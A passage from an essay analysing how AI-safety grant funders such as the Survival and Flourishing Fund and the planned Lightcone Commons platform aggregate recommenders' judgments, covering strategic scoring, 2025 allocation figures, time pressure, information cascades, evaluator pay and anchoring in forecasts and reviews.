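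Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Chen in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects* that the funder decides last and can check whether anyone is gaming the system. This check probably works best when recommenders explain their reasoning, since it is hard to tell from a low score alone whether it is strategic or sincere.

Mowshowitz thought everyone in the 2021 round tried to cooperate. Recommenders also had selfish reasons to behave well, because one who went too far could lose influence over the money and not be invited back. As in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, the same incentive could discourage an honest recommender from defending a view the funder would find ridiculous.

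### What the 2025 results show

The 2025 round had six recommenders in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, which focused on avoiding concentrations of power, and three in the Fairness Track, which focused on helping disempowered people. Three of the twelve chose to stay anonymous to the public. The fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves, weighted so that each person had equal influence.

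| Source of the recommendation | People | Expected amount | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average | – | – | $3.58 million |

The twelve recommenders' influence on the result was far from equal. Per recommender, the Freedom Track recommended about $4.7 million, the Main Track $2.5 million and the Fairness Track $0.6 million. The differences may reflect how much Tallinn trusted the recommenders, how many good uses for money they saw, or both.

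The simulated average directed only about a tenth of the money. Of the 88 grants on the public list, 57 included no money from it, and 30 came entirely from a single track. For example, SecureDNA received $1.5 million, nearly all from the Main Track, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $1.6 million, nearly all from the Freedom Track. Neither got anything from the simulated average. The average supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to the research group FAR AI.

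These figures fit the idea that the S-process funds projects with a few strong supporters, but they don't prove it. An applicant may have received nothing from the average because others had already met its needs. A track's total also combines several people, so it doesn't show whether one enthusiast was responsible. MIRI may have received little from the Main Track because its president, Nate Soares, was a recommender there. In the 2021 round, recommenders with a conflict of interest couldn't fund the applicant concerned and could join the discussion only to answer questions.

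The announcement lists final amounts but not the recommenders' first curves, so readers can't see how much the discussions changed the recommendations. The closest thing to an earlier judgment is the Speculation Grant, a smaller, faster grant that people called speculators can approve while the main round is under way. In seven of the 88 cases, the Speculation Grant was larger than the amount finally recommended, by $590,000 in total.

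The list shows good agreement between speculators and recommenders, but it may overstate that agreement because it leaves out applicants that received a Speculation Grant and no later recommendation, which are the clearest cases of disagreement. Some of the agreement might also come from anchoring, if recommenders could see the earlier grants while drawing their curves.

The fund could save each recommender's first curves, rerun the allocation with them, and compare the resulting grants with the actual ones. This would show which applicants gained or lost from discussion, but not whether the changes were improvements. To assess that, the fund could ask outside experts a few years later to evaluate the projects whose funding changed most, without telling them whether it had gone up or down.

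### Time pressure and other people's opinions

Recommenders have little time to form opinions of their own. In the 2021 round that Mowshowitz described, six people allocated $9.6 million. They properly investigated only some applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. Otherwise, they relied heavily on existing impressions and the opinions of people they trusted. Mowshowitz saw information cascades in which earlier funding decisions were copied, and thought that some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants on remarkably little evidence.

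Connections therefore helped applicants. Recommenders gave the benefit of the doubt to organizations linked to the effective altruism movement, while a vague remark about someone's competence could considerably hurt an applicant's chances. Both effects can make recommenders' errors more alike, even if the recommenders draw their curves in private.

A larger request could also lead to a larger grant. By default, the curves fell in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last. Suppose one applicant asks for $1 million and another for $100,000, recommenders accept these figures as the most each could use, and the first dollar to each is equally valuable. If money runs out when a further dollar is worth 60% as much as the first, the applicants get $400,000 and $40,000. Recommenders could change the curves to correct for this, but Mowshowitz didn't think they came close to doing so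 fully.

Social influence also limited a lone recommender's power to get a project funded. Recommenders could fund a project that others considered harmful, but they took each other's objections seriously, and many such projects received no funding. The recommenders who backed them may have learned about real dangers or given in to avoid conflict. Mowshowitz's account gives some support to both explanations, since he described both a spirit of cooperation and considerable risk aversion.

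At first, the recommenders could formally object to a grant. If any of them did, the applicant would still get the money, but the fund would leave the grant off the public list. Mowshowitz and others realized that anyone who didn't object would then seem to have endorsed the grant. The recommenders unanimously gave up the right to object, so they could stay silent about a grant without appearing to approve of it.

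Applicants also needed less enthusiasm from recommenders when more money was available. Each of the six recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million if they had controlled all of it, so an applicant often had to persuade only one of them that its project was better than saving the money. By 2026, Mowshowitz would have given his choices far more money than the round had. When money is that scarce, lukewarm support from one person is much less likely to be enough.

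The time pressure on recommenders has increased. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications, even after a new preliminary stage filtered out those without an initial endorsement. The fund expects recommenders to spend 30 hours on the round, which leaves about nine minutes per application if they hold no meetings and do no research on anyone in particular. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, as he had in earlier rounds, and still felt short of time. Better software and AI tools helped, but he thought the process was clearly breaking down.

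The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires recommenders to at least skim every application that has received a Speculation Grant. This gives unfamiliar applicants a chance to be noticed. However, a recommender who has nine minutes for an application may have to judge an unfamiliar project by its reputation, and twelve hurried impressions of the same reputation provide much less information than twelve independent evaluations. The fund might get better information by randomly assigning each application to three recommenders and asking them for a careful private estimate. The other recommenders could still read it.

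The people running a process also decide which judgments can affect the result. Habryka told Chen that the fund had recently blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy organizations, delaying, by his guess, $3 million to $10 million. He was planning a competing platform, so he wasn't a neutral observer. Still, his complaint identifies a real limitation, because recommenders' independent judgments have no effect on a grant that the organizers won't allow.

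### Several funders looking at the same evaluations

Habryka's new platform extends the S-process to many funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the platform's first round to distribute $15–25 million, with later rounds every three months. The planned funders included Tallinn, Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Fund, which makes grants mainly for AI safety, was expected to contribute about $2 million.

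Funders can support projects directly or rely on evaluators, who do the same job as recommenders. Both enter the order in which they would fund projects. When two of them want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

Evaluators don't have to review every application. Mowshowitz, who joined the first round, planned to ignore most applications outside his main areas of interest. This should let evaluators review each application more carefully, but fewer people will judge each one. If only one evaluator looks closely at a biosecurity project, there is only one informed opinion about it on the platform, however many funders later rely on that opinion.

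The platform encourages evaluators to share their evaluations with all the funders and each other, though evaluators can restrict access. Funders can also watch the evaluators' debates. Openness makes it easier to find mistakes and helps funders decide whom to trust. But evaluators who read a colleague's verdict first may pay less attention to the evidence, as people did in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments. The platform could keep most of the benefits of openness by hiding others' evaluations of a project until an evaluator has entered a first opinion.

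Evaluators receive 2% of the money given on their recommendations, so one who directs $3 million earns $60,000. This pay makes it easier for them to spend time on the work, but it also rewards them for winning funders' trust, which isn't quite the same as being right. An evaluator who expects funders to dislike a strange project has a financial reason to leave it out of their recommendations, even if it would be the best use of the money.

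Habryka wants the platform to help funders avoid duplicating work and to help applicants reach several funders at once. It has already imported recent applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose head, Caleb Parikh, agreed to be an evaluator. Funds that join can keep their own decision procedures, but they can also read everyone else's evaluations. This could remove an unintended benefit of the old system, in which an applicant rejected by one funder could go to another that had formed its own opinion. If all the funders read the same negative evaluation, the applicant may effectively get only one chance.

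Speculators on the new platform, called direct grantors, get feedback on their judgment. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the evaluators also decide to fund it in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Funders can give more to grantors whose choices look good in retrospect. The feedback arrives within months, which is fast for philanthropy. But it directly measures whether the grantor predicted the evaluators' opinions, so a grantor could do very well by learning the evaluators' prejudices. The 2022 persuasion tournament similarly rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about distant risks.

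### Forecasts about grants and reviews of an argument

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has staff attach probability forecasts to grants. For example, a staff member might give an 80% chance that a grantee will publish a new safety test within a year. The outcome is known soon enough for the staff member to learn from it.

A person can be well calibrated and still be a poor judge of grants. If grantees meet 80% of their milestones, someone who forecasts 80% every time will be perfectly calibrated, even if they can't tell a strong grantee from a weak one. The funder can check for that skill by seeing whether grantees with higher forecasts meet more of their milestones.

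Even a very accurate forecaster may choose the wrong projects, because a grantee can publish its safety test on time and find that nobody uses it. Forecasts can't show what would have happened without the grant, or what rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. They are most useful for testing the specific expectations behind a grant. A second staff member could forecast the same milestone without seeing the first forecast, which would show whether combining two people's forecasts is more accurate than relying on one.

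Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems that seek power threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own, so his may have influenced theirs.

When a reviewer's probability is close to Carlsmith's, a reader can't tell whether the argument persuaded the reviewer, Carlsmith's number anchored them, or they already agreed. A very different probability is easier to interpret, because anchoring would normally have pulled it closer. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities with Carlsmith's could also count his opinion more than once, as when the colleagues in the earlier example deferred to the head of their team.

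A funder commissioning such reviews could first send reviewers the definitions and the steps of the argument, with all the probabilities removed. Without the definitions, reviewers might answer a different question, as some Anthropic employees seem to have done. After writing down their own probabilities, the reviewers could read the full report and answer again. Publishing both sets of answers would show how much each reviewer had changed their mind, and readers who wanted opinions not directly influenced by Carlsmith's numbers could use the first set.
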